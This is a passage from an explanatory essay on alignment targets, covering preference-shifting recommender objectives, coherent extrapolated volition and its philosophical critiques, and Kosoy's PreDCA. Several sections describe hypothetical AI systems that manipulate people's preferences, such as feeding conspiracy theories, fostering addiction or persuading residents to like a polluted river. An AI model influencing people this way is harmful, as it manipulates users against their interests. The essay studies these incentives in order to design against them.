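Another approach scores the AI's actions by the preferences a person would have had without it. Under *natural shifts reward*, each possible cognitive state counts in proportion to its probability at that step if the AI had done nothing. Bob would have stayed in his natural state, so the AI leaves him alone. People can still grow and change under this objective, but they miss out on improvements the AI could have helped them make. The objective also doesn't protect Derek, who would have gone on dreaming of poetry without the assistant. The scores he gives as a dreamer therefore count at every step, and the assistant pushes him into poetry.

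*Constrained real-time reward* rules out influence directly. The AI may choose only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops just as it would have without the AI, and among these it maximises real-time reward. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it also prevents an AI therapist or tutor from changing how people think, which is how therapists and tutors do much of their good. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI can do nothing.

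Designers could also use *myopic reward*, under which the AI considers only the next step and the person's current scores. It will not give up 100 points now to make Bob easier to please later. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories, it keeps showing them to him. It also serves clickbait, which people click on now and resent afterwards. A longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait, which was one reason YouTube tried one, but it also lets the system discover that it can make users addicted.

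It can be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but did so to lengthen the user's whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy of a system that plans ahead.

### Choosing the right self

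With *privileged reward*, designers pick one cognitive state they consider correct and score everything by it, even if the person is never actually in that state. CEV is one such proposal. If the designers pick natural Bob, the AI leaves him alone, and if they pick influenced Bob, it always shows him conspiracy theories. The choice looks easy because most of us think natural Bob is right.

In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing. While she is tired, she does not want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she would object. Her scores have the same structure as Bob's, but here many people would favour the preferences she has after the AI has changed her. Others would call the nudge paternalistic.

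If the right answers are to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no general rule based only on the scores can give both. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the model omits relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise is healthy. But they doubt that designers could collect every such fact for every situation, especially on a social network, where almost any post may influence someone's politics or hobbies.

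Their own proposal, *ParetoUD*, avoids choosing one self over the others. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which requires that the person, in every reachable cognitive state, score the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that meet this requirement, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but all the Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, natural Bob objects to every showing, so the AI does nothing. It also does nothing in Diana's case, and she stays on the couch.

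### What counts as doing nothing

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare the AI's policy with doing nothing. Doing nothing is hard to define even for one recommender system, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They still find the baseline useful for theory, and recommend more caution about influence wherever the baseline is hard to define.

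How people's preferences would change if AI did nothing is much harder to define once AI systems set prices, allocate hospital beds, write most of the news and advise ministers. If doing nothing means switching these systems off, the result would be a disaster and would probably change what people want faster than any recommender could. If it means letting them carry on as they did yesterday, then yesterday's influence counts as natural. Designers could instead try to estimate how people would have developed without AI, but after a generation or two nobody would be left who had grown up without it, so the estimate would rest on guesswork.

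Designers might avoid some of this by assessing one system at a time, with the others still running. But if a thousand systems each nudge people slightly towards the same view, removing any one would make almost no difference. Each would appear to have little influence, even though together they had changed what everyone wanted.

### Real change and noise

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows everyone's reward functions. In practice, it has to infer them from what people say and do, and people's words and actions vary even when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

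The researchers invited participants to five sessions over about two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order to make them harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. They were more consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient than when the features conflicted. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement was lower between sessions further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

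Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. These participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. The recorded choices fit both explanations, and the researchers conclude that AI developers will also have to ask people for their reasons.

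Unstable answers made people harder to predict. An AI model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can be right both times when someone answers the same question differently. But for the least stable group, errors also generally increased with the number of questions since training, as they would if people's views were really shifting.

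The study covers laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a period of days, so it cannot show how much moral views change over a decade. But it does make relying on one moment's preferences look riskier, because an AI that follows what someone wants on a particular day may be following preferences that a lack of sleep has altered.

### Which changes should count

A *legitimate preference change* is one that should count in deciding what to do for a person, unlike one produced by manipulation or coercion. The easiest case is someone learning what she wanted all along, because an AI can aim at those underlying wants. This does not help when her values themselves change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such change can happen by choice, through a transforming experience, or by drift.

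Nora Ammann has called this the problem of legitimate value change. Human values are malleable, and she tries to separate the legitimate ways of changing them from the illegitimate ones. Without a distinction like this, an AI either treats a good education and a cult as equivalent or avoids influencing anyone at all. Philosophers have not agreed on which ways are legitimate. One suggestion is to ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome. Alice might accept an assistant that taught her to like vegetables but not one that taught her to stop worrying. DR-MDPs leave out these preferences about change, because their reward functions score what the AI does but cannot directly score a move from one set of preferences to another.

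Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI cannot avoid influencing what people want, and that designers should therefore set limits on how it does so. On their account, preferences have layers (passing wants, practical goals, identity and values), and people partly form them through using tools and talking to others. The AI would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

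- It must not put the layers into too much conflict, for example by feeding a passing want at the expense of a lasting commitment.
- The person must not look back on the whole period with too much regret.
- Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- The AI must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what she wants.
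- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The constraint on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because the person judges with the preferences she has at the end. Influenced Bob regrets nothing. He has other protection, though, since conspiracy theories would make his beliefs less accurate. Someone whose AI companion has gradually made her crave its company may believe nothing false, so for her much depends on the limit on influence. This requires that

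Σ_t d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

where d measures the distance between her expected preferences under the AI's policy π and under the baseline π₀, and B is the total influence allowed. A second limit applies to each step. Because the formula compares averages, it could miss a policy that was equally likely to push her to either of two opposite extremes, since the average might not move. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence compares the probabilities of all the paths her preferences might take, so it would detect this.

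Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. Their own limit also needs a baseline, and they leave its choice open. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline without intervention would be a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because protecting someone's agency might then require changing what they want. Kanwal and Tran have not tested their framework and do not claim that its constraints are the only correct ones. The framework requires designers to state how much influence they consider acceptable, but they still need some view of what a good change is before choosing B.

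### What happens to induced wants

Under each objective, how the AI should handle induced wants depends on whether an AI has already created them. The table shows what the AI should do both when Bob starts in his natural state and when some earlier system has already made him a believer.

| Objective | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob is already a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Creates the want, given three or more steps | Keeps feeding it |
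| Final | Creates the want, even with one step | Keeps feeding it |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Keeps feeding it, and revives it if it fades |
| Natural shifts | Leaves him alone | Feeds it for as long as it would have lasted anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Leaves him alone | Lets it fade |
| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Keeps feeding it |
| Privileged | Depends on the self chosen | Depends on the self chosen |
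| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Lets it fade |

The entry for natural shifts assumes that the AI plans once, at the start. If it instead replans at every step and treats Bob's current state as the new starting point, Bob will always be a believer who wants another conspiracy theory, so the AI will never stop providing them.

Bob is also an easy case because his belief disappears as soon as the AI leaves him alone. A harder case is people who have grown up with AI companions and would keep wanting them whatever any new system did. Constrained real-time reward would require the new system to serve that want, since the system could not influence people to give it up. Under ParetoUD, the system could wean people off their companions only if the selves who love those companions agreed. An early system could therefore carelessly create wants that even a careful successor would have to preserve.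 To set those wants aside, designers would have to give other preferences more weight, perhaps the ones people had before AI, and justify doing so.

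## How extrapolated volition works and whether it has one answer

Extrapolated volition lets an AI look beyond what people want now. For someone attached to the AI companion she grew up with, the AI asks what she would want if she knew how the companion had shaped her, had thought about it for a long time, and had become more like the person she hopes to be. She might give the companion up, as people sometimes drop a cause when they realise they joined it to impress a friend, or she might want it as much as ever. The AI's conclusion depends on how it works this out and on whether the question has one answer.

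### From a mind to a volition

The AI starts with a model of each person's mind, which Yudkowsky suggests could be a complete readout of the brain or a rougher approximation. A procedure he calls the *dynamic* then derives what the person would want if they were improved in certain ways. Not every such procedure would succeed. For example, a program could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and treat the movement of its leaves as his wishes, a result Fred would presumably reject.

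Yudkowsky defines the result the AI should approximate by imagining that the improvements are actually made. Someone would put new knowledge into your mind, have you think for a year, or watch you grow up for another fifty years, and then see what you believed. The AI has to predict what you would believe without doing any of this to you.

Yudkowsky describes the improvements in four phrases. *Knew more* covers factual mistakes, such as Fred's guess about the diamond. *Thought faster* covers problems that people could solve with what they already know. For example, you might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends this phrase to include thinking better.

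The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* is more contentious. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI can see from Fred's mind that he simply hates Steve and made up the explanation afterwards. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. More generally, the AI should check whether Fred wants a desire to count before working out what follows from it.

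*Had grown up farther together* refers to social life. People form their views partly by arguing with one another, so the AI must predict those arguments too. Yudkowsky doesn't want it to work out what you would become if you made every decision alone in a padded cell. The AI can leave out influences that people would not want to shape them, such as the most irresistible trash television.

The AI estimates a range of possible volitions and how likely each one is. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. It then looks for an action that is good enough on most of the possibilities, though this may not be the best action for any particular person. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want something like emergency first aid for civilisation and would then want to decide their own future. He intends the procedure as a temporary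 first step, which people's extrapolated volitions could replace with something else.

### Spread, muddle and distance

One way an extrapolation can be unreliable is *spread*, Yudkowsky's word for unpredictability. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, because your wants depend on chance events or on things the AI cannot compute. Extrapolating your wish to be a better person can reduce spread. You may be unable to decide between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City, but a nicer version of you might predictably move to Australia. Extrapolating that wish can also increase spread, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become affects hundreds of later decisions.

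*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one, but complain indignantly that you wanted one if you didn't.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious, but only after a long education. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his change of heart about Steve is at a medium one.

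When an extrapolated self is very distant from the present person, its wishes can more easily justify the AI in stopping people from doing something than in encouraging them to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that your unimaginably distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they already have.

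This rule is more cautious than it may sound, because the agreement it requires also depends on how much a warning would rule out. A warning against one narrow kind of future needs little agreement, but a warning against nearly everything would need a great deal, because it would in effect dictate what happens.

When spread and muddle become too great, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

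Within two days, Yudkowsky added second thoughts about parts of this to the same text. He worried that strict rules about agreement might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' original design. He now thought such rules probably belonged in a system people might later choose to live under, and that the first version should include them only if they did not interfere with replacing it.

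### Why CEV should not be the first goal

In 2004, Yudkowsky said he might scrap the idea the following year. He kept it, but has become more cautious about when to use it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an AI alignment reference site, reserves CEV for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. It says the builders should start with an AI that carries out a limited task and gets the world out of immediate danger. They might agree to attempt CEV with their second AI.

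One reason is that many things must work first. Phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values, so programmers may be unable to write them directly as code. They might need to build an AI that learns goals from people, teach it to do what they know they mean, and only then ask it to carry out CEV. On this account, probably no one would get all this right in the first AI smarter than humans.

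Arbital also has a 2023 note, signed with Yudkowsky's initials, that is more pessimistic. After discussing a flaw in one way of combining people's extrapolated wishes, he adds that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for "baseline humans" (people with ordinary human intelligence) to attempt at all, even if they had a long time to deliberate.

These doubts are mostly about whether people could build a machine that finds the answer. The account still presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that its builders could align perfectly. That assumes there is an answer to find, which philosophers had questioned before Yudkowsky proposed CEV.

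### Can one person judge all her possible lives?

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to pursue if he considered his actual situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Railton asks what a fully informed version of you would want *you* to want, because that version may want different things for itself. For example, it might long to work on a mathematical problem that you could never understand.

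Michael Smith gave a similar account of reasons for action. Roughly, you have a reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your circumstances. His account also requires extrapolation to converge, because he thought there would be no such reasons unless fully rational people agreed about what to want done in those circumstances. He expected that they would agree.

These theories are attractive partly because they connect what is good for someone with what moves her. Loeb (1995) worries in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that without this connection, it would be unclear why someone should take an interest in her own good. The connection weakens as the ideal self becomes less like the actual person.

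Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Suppose a woman is choosing between life as a nun and as a touring musician. To be fully informed, she must know what each life is like from the inside. If she tries one after the other, the first changes how she experiences the second, because a nun who remembers being on tour does not experience the convent as a nun who has never left her village does. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she must still have some particular character when she compares the lives. That character may be unlike both the nun's and the musician's, and different characters could rank the two lives differently.

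Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate possible lives from any standpoint other than the ones those lives would give us. A woman who could become a nun or a musician may judge both lives by their devotion if she becomes a nun, and by their freedom if she becomes a musician. If her ideal self judges them by something else, it is unclear why the actual woman should follow that judgment.

With more computing power, an AI might describe each life accurately without having to live it. But it would still need a standard for comparing the lives, and the descriptions do not supply one, so that part of the problem is one of definition.

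Removing a person's limits may also change how she values things. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that these limits help shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do". A person with only one life may treasure her choice of career or partner because it means giving up others. A being who has experienced every career and every marriage might not understand why that choice mattered to her.

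A fully informed version of a person might also pity her. A reader's comment on Arbital discusses Sobel's objection that this ideal adviser might find the actual person's life so inferior that it would recommend death. The commenter suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her as misinformed rather than hopeless, and could tell her how to improve her life. This makes the advice easier to trust, but the adviser no longer has full information.

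### Why should an ideal self have authority?

We ask the time of someone who can read a working watch because her answer tracks a fact that does not depend on her. *Why idealize?* (Enoch 2005) argues that people who define value by ideal responses cannot defend idealising in this way. On their view, a thing is valuable *because* the ideal self would respond to it favourably, so there is no independent fact about its value for the ideal self to get right. They therefore need some other reason to prefer the ideal self's responses to the actual person's.

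Sobel replied that these philosophers do have a reason to privilege some of our responses over others. Roughly, a desire based on a mistake is not really directed at the thing as it is. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, does not want to drink petrol. Enoch again presses these philosophers for a reason in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply works well for factual mistakes, including Fred's guess about the boxes. It works less well for Fred's desire to murder Steve, because Fred knows who Steve is and what murder would do to him. The AI therefore has to choose between two of Fred's desires.

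Another defence compares value with colour. Perhaps a tomato is red only because of how it looks to people, but we still judge its colour by how it looks in daylight to people with normal sight, not by how it looks under a green lamp. So a property can depend on people's responses without depending on all of them. However, people largely agree about good conditions for seeing colours, but they don't agree about good conditions for forming values. For example, some would recommend a year of solitary meditation and others a year of argument with strangers.

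The blog post *Against Utilitarianism* quotes an argument like Enoch's but expresses uncertainty about how relevant it is to CEV. Its relevance depends on what CEV is for. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that CEV has no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He wanted a way for the builders of a powerful AI to avoid imposing their own values on everyone. For that purpose, CEV only has to be fairer than the alternatives. But Arbital pairs CEV with the theory that "right" means what an ideal version of the speaker would want, and Enoch's challenge applies directly to that theory.

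Even if CEV is a fair policy, it may not bind the people it is meant for. Murphy compares ideal advisers with John Rawls's imaginary contract, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Critics of Rawls asked why a decision by imaginary people should bind real ones. A person might ask the same if her AI overruled her because of what another version of her would have said.

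### The many possible idealisations

Suppose an ideal self should have a say. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that there may be many candidates for that self and nothing to single one out.

If programmers had written "maximise paperclips" in one part of a simple machine's code, they could make the machine cleverer while leaving that part alone, and check afterwards that its goal hadn't changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such part. Their values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and moods, and idealisation is supposed to produce clear values from that mixture. The designers of an idealisation process therefore can't require it to leave the person's values unchanged.

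He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines and compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. He also says it would be a terrible mistake for the ordinary Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead. Either galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or he has gone mad, and the thought experiment assumes that the ordinary Joe would agree with him after going through the process that produced him. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is a volition at a long distance.

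The same difficulty arises in a smaller, hypothetical case. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. You are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. If your ideal self has read everything, it has read this novel and been converted. You would call that change brainwashing now and insight after reading the novel, and no independent fact about value determines which description is correct.

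Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is for the designers to look for a procedure that the facts alone favour, such as giving the person full information. But even with all the facts, she would still have to decide how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, and which of two conflicting desires to give up.

They could use whatever procedure she favours now, but she may be as unsure about procedures as about everything else, and she could also be wrong about them. This option also gives her views about how to reflect more weight than her other wants. Carlsmith asks why, when someone has a cruel desire and also wishes not to have it, the wish should take priority, since both are desires. The AI made the same choice when it set aside Fred's wish to kill Steve.

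Or they could use the procedure she would favour once idealised. This is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system. Bad procedures could also pass this test. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing, because it led her to pursue them.

Yudkowsky anticipated this circularity and proposed starting from the person as she is. The AI asks what she would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then asks that slightly wiser person the same question, and tracks the growing distance from the original. A reader of Carlsmith's essay similarly suggested that people take very small steps and let each new self approve the next. The reader thought this would help with obvious and urgent faults, but that the hard questions about how to idealise would then return.

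Starting from the actual person avoids the circle, but the result may depend on where she starts and which steps she takes. Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought different definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he was willing to settle for any that gave people a good place to live. But choosing an endpoint because it is a good place to live relies partly on a standard other than extrapolation.

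### The same arguments in a different order

Extrapolation is *path dependent* if its result depends on the steps taken to reach it. Learning facts doesn't have to be path dependent. An ideal reasoner who learns that box A is empty and box B contains a diamond ends up with the same beliefs whichever fact comes first. But the order of arguments can affect people's values if they judge each new argument by the values they hold when they encounter it.

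Nadia, a hypothetical donor, gives half her charity money to strangers overseas and half to her home town. She is about to read two books. One argues that distance makes no moral difference, and the other argues that a good person stands by the community that raised them. She reads both carefully, but a book moves her more if she already sympathises with it.

Here is a simple model with invented numbers. Let w be the share Nadia gives to strangers, and assume it also measures her sympathy with the book about them. Reading that book closes a fraction w of the gap between her share and 100%, so w becomes w + w(1 − w). Reading the book about home closes a fraction 1 − w of the gap between her share and zero, so w becomes w − (1 − w)w, or w².

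If Nadia reads about strangers first, their share of the money rises from 50% to 75% and then falls to about 56%. If she reads about home first, their share falls to 25% and then rises to about 44%. She reads the same arguments either way, but the order determines whether strangers or the town get most of the money. More reflection makes the difference larger, as the table shows for the case where she keeps rereading both books in the same order.

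| Times she has read both books | Share to strangers if she reads about them first | Share to strangers if she reads about home first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

After five rounds, both Nadias know everything in both books, and each thinks the other has made a serious moral mistake. An AI could average their views, but that would bring it back to an even split, which both now reject.

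In this model, the order affects the result only for people who start by giving strangers between about 38% and 62%. People who start above that range end up giving strangers nearly everything in either order, and people who start below it end up giving them almost nothing.

Agreement between extrapolations doesn't show that a want is really the person's own, because the influence that induced the want can also produce the agreement. Suppose an AI adviser talks Nadia up to 70% before anyone extrapolates her volition. Both orders now lead to the same place, so her volition looks determinate, but the adviser caused that agreement.

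It is hard to test how closely real people resemble Nadia, because nobody can live through both orders. Carlsmith thinks much of how people ordinarily form their values depends on luck. For example, someone meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. He says such accidents might still matter under better conditions, but he also allows that reflection might lead to much the same values whatever the order.

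### Acting on what converges

An AI may not need a complete answer. LessWrong's entry on CEV quotes Yudkowsky as clarifying that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated volitions that are coherent. He was not predicting that the volitions would be coherent overall. Where reflection could lead to several stable results, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the decision to people.

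This works fairly well for Nadia. Both later versions of her want the money to reach someone who needs it, so the AI can protect it from thieves and warn her about fraudulent charities, while leaving her to decide how to split it. Carlsmith likewise doubts that many of his plausible ideal selves want to eat bricks or torture cats, so he can treat both as mistakes without knowing which ideal self is best.

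Arbital has a similar case about inconsistent tastes. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits all three preferences, but a helper could offer her all three toppings at once and see which she takes. Or the helper could let her choose the topping and make sure nobody has poisoned the pizza.

These examples are easy partly because the AI can wait. If Nadia's money must go out today, holding it back affects both the town and the strangers. An AI with much more power would face many decisions like this, such as whether to allow a technology that will permanently change how people think. To keep options open, it would then have to judge which options matter most.

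It is also unknown how much of people's extrapolated volitions would converge. If nothing does, Arbital's account recommends that the designers assume they chose a silly definition of volition and think again. It warns them against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably have flaws nobody could see.

Some people have more reason than others to hope for convergence. Another of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that someone unsure of her values has little to lose by deferring to whatever reflection produces. Someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks is worth fighting for, and the process that replaces it may be partly arbitrary.

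### Treating the choice as one's own

Carlsmith argues that the person has to choose. He describes a friend who was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. What the friend would become under some conditions is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. On this view, ideal selves are like advisers, and a person creates some of her values by choosing which advice to take.

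Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it less as he imagines it building new minds and civilisations he can no longer understand. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule about distant selves, but Carlsmith has the living person decide when the advice has become too strange to follow.

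This avoids having to find a single correct idealisation, but critics may feel it also gives up what they wanted from an idealisation, because if Nadia's choice creates the standard, it is hard to say how she could choose badly. Carlsmith admits he has not fully worked out how such choices differ from arbitrary ones.

It also changes the AI's role. The AI can show Nadia where each book might lead her, but it cannot finish the calculation without her. She has to be alive, understand what the AI tells her, and have enough control for her decision to count.

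### What extrapolation needs from living people

To predict how people would have grown up together, an AI has to start from how they live together now. If most people do most of their talking to AI systems, the AI must either include those conversations and partly predict the effects of its own influence, or leave them out and invent a social life that nobody has. Yudkowsky noticed a related loop in 2004: the AI is supposed to look ahead to what people will later value, but its own actions will be among the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

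He also warned people not to treat their extrapolated volitions as an oracle. He thought CEV should help without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies. CEV works by extrapolating how people puzzle things out. If people always deferred to it, consulting it might one day become the only method they knew, and CEV would have no other reasoning to extrapolate.

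This counts against using ideal selves as advisers the way Carlsmith suggests. An adviser who understands you better than you do is hard to disagree with, and you may get out of practice at disagreeing. Yudkowsky's solution also has a drawback, since an AI that acts on people's volitions without explaining itself leaves them less able to object.

Dependence could have the same effect without any oracle. People who never have to decide anything important may stop forming views about it. The AI could use the views they or their grandparents held when people still made such decisions, but it would then be serving an earlier population.

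Another problem is that if the only way to learn what someone would think after fifty years is to simulate her in great detail, the simulation may be a person. Yudkowsky replied that we already predict other people roughly without creating new ones in our heads. Perfect prediction is impossible because of quantum chance. A ban on conscious simulations might limit what the AI could predict about individuals, while some predictions about billions of people might still be reliable enough for emergency help. But he worried that the ban might bias the results or stop the extrapolation from getting started. It might even keep the AI from working out which simulations are conscious.

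Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI and decision theory, thinks this problem is central to what a preference is. On his account, your present wants are not your preference, because you endorse working out a better judgement that you have not yet reached. He thinks you should have authority over that process, which might resemble living a very long life. If even a superintelligence can predict the outcome only by running the process in detail, then running it matters morally about as much as living that life would. If you want company, the process has to contain a whole society, and someone has to decide how to organise that society before anyone in it has a finished preference to go by.

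Another participant in the same discussion saw no difficulty here, because an AI that does what you want will let you work out your preferences by living if that is what you want. This seems right as long as you are alive to do it. After extinction, the AI would have to either use a rough model of the dead, which might miss the decisions they had not yet made, or simulate them closely enough to find out. Such a close simulation might create new people, who could have their own views about whether to finish someone else's deliberations.

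## Fixing the target to people as they were before AI

An AI cannot change what people wanted before it existed. Several proposals therefore base the target on people as they were at a *reference date*, usually just before the AI starts to affect them, so that no later event, including extinction, can change the target.

### Two readings of "what people want"

Suppose a town builds an AI in 2030 and tells it to do what the residents want. They want a clean river. Cleaning it would cost $100 million, while a campaign to make everyone like the river brown would cost $1 million. If the instruction refers to whatever the town's residents want later, the campaign is the cheaper way to carry it out. If it refers to what the residents wanted in 2030, the campaign achieves nothing, because the river is still brown.

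The philosopher Saul Kripke called a term a *rigid designator* if it refers to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. "Richard Nixon" is a rigid designator, but "the winner of the 1968 US presidential election" is not, because it would have referred to Hubert Humphrey if Humphrey had won.

An AI choosing what to do compares possible futures, so a similar distinction applies to its target. On the non-rigid reading, it judges each future by what the people living in that future want, while on the rigid reading it judges every future by the same wants. The target "what people wanted in 2030" is rigid enough for this purpose, because every future the AI can still bring about has the same 2030 in its past. It isn't strictly rigid, since history could have gone differently before then. The target has to fix what people want as well as who the people are, because the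 campaign would still work if the target were whatever these same residents came to want.

After extinction, the non-rigid reading gives odd results. If the instruction is to leave no resident with an unsatisfied want, an empty town satisfies it, which gives the AI a reason to empty the town. If the instruction is to satisfy as many wants as possible, an empty town scores zero whether or not the river is clean. On the rigid reading, the AI should still clean the river.

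The rigid reading removes the AI's reason to make people easier to please, but it can give the AI another reason to influence them. If later residents want to dam the river, the AI may find it easiest to persuade them to love it as it is. The initial-reward objective had the same problem when it led an AI to revive Bob's belief in conspiracy theories.

### Finding the person who started the AI

The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy has proposed that an AI work out for itself whose goals it should serve. Under Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), the AI looks for the agents that caused it to exist, identifies its user among them, and pursues that user's goals. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a later version called physicalist superimitation, which she has since renamed computational superimitation.

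If a programmer called Ruth starts such an AI, it first identifies which computations are taking place in the world. It tests for each one by checking whether the world would look different if that computation had a different result. For example, if 7 × 8 equaled 54, a calculator working it out would show 54 instead of 56, so the calculator is running that computation.

Next, the AI looks for computations that behave like agents. PreDCA measures how well a program G pursues a possible goal, written as a utility function U:

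g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

Here G* is the program's actual policy, and π is a policy chosen at random. If only one random policy in 1,024 would score at least as well on U, then g is 10. The AI then subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Without this penalty, even a table would score very highly on the goal of being exactly that table.

Many agents could have prevented the AI from existing, including Ruth and perhaps her cat, which could have damaged the power cable, so Kosoy suggests identifying the user by her close contact with the AI. Ruth reads everything it prints, and it watches her through a camera, so each quickly affects the other. The AI discards any theory of the world in which it doesn't find exactly one user.

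Finally, it infers Ruth's utility function only from Ruth as she was before it began to affect her, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under that function. It therefore gains nothing by changing her goals afterwards. The theory treats her as a program, so the inference can use what she would have done in situations she never met as well as what she did.

### Slips, goals and simulations

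The goal the AI infers may depend on small details of the method. Suppose Ruth chooses between tea and coffee 20 times and takes tea 18 times. She may have wanted tea every time and slipped twice, or she may have wanted coffee on those two occasions. Assume that all sequences of choices are equally likely at random, and that "prefers tea" takes 5 bits to write down. Of the 2²⁰ possible sequences, 211 contain at least 18 teas, so g is about 12.3, and subtracting the 5 bits gives a score of 7.3. "Prefers tea except on those two occasions" fits perfectly, so g is 20, but naming the two occasions takes another 7.6 bits. Its score is 7.4 minus the bits needed to write "except". Whether the AI infers that Ruth made two mistakes therefore depends on how many bits that word takes.

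Kosoy recognises a related problem. The AI can infer a utility function more or less perfectly only for an agent that already pursues it perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. For any other agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. She suggests that the AI's advantage over the agent could come from greater computing power. Her conjecture that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its utility function almost uniquely was false as stated, though other versions may be true.

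Critics often object that people don't have utility functions at all. Kosoy replies that we already treat people as having fairly well-defined values whenever we call an AI good or safe. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. But the comparison only helps if reasonable ways of filling in the details give similar answers, as they do for the sun. They may not for someone like Nadia, who would end up with opposite values depending on which book she read first.

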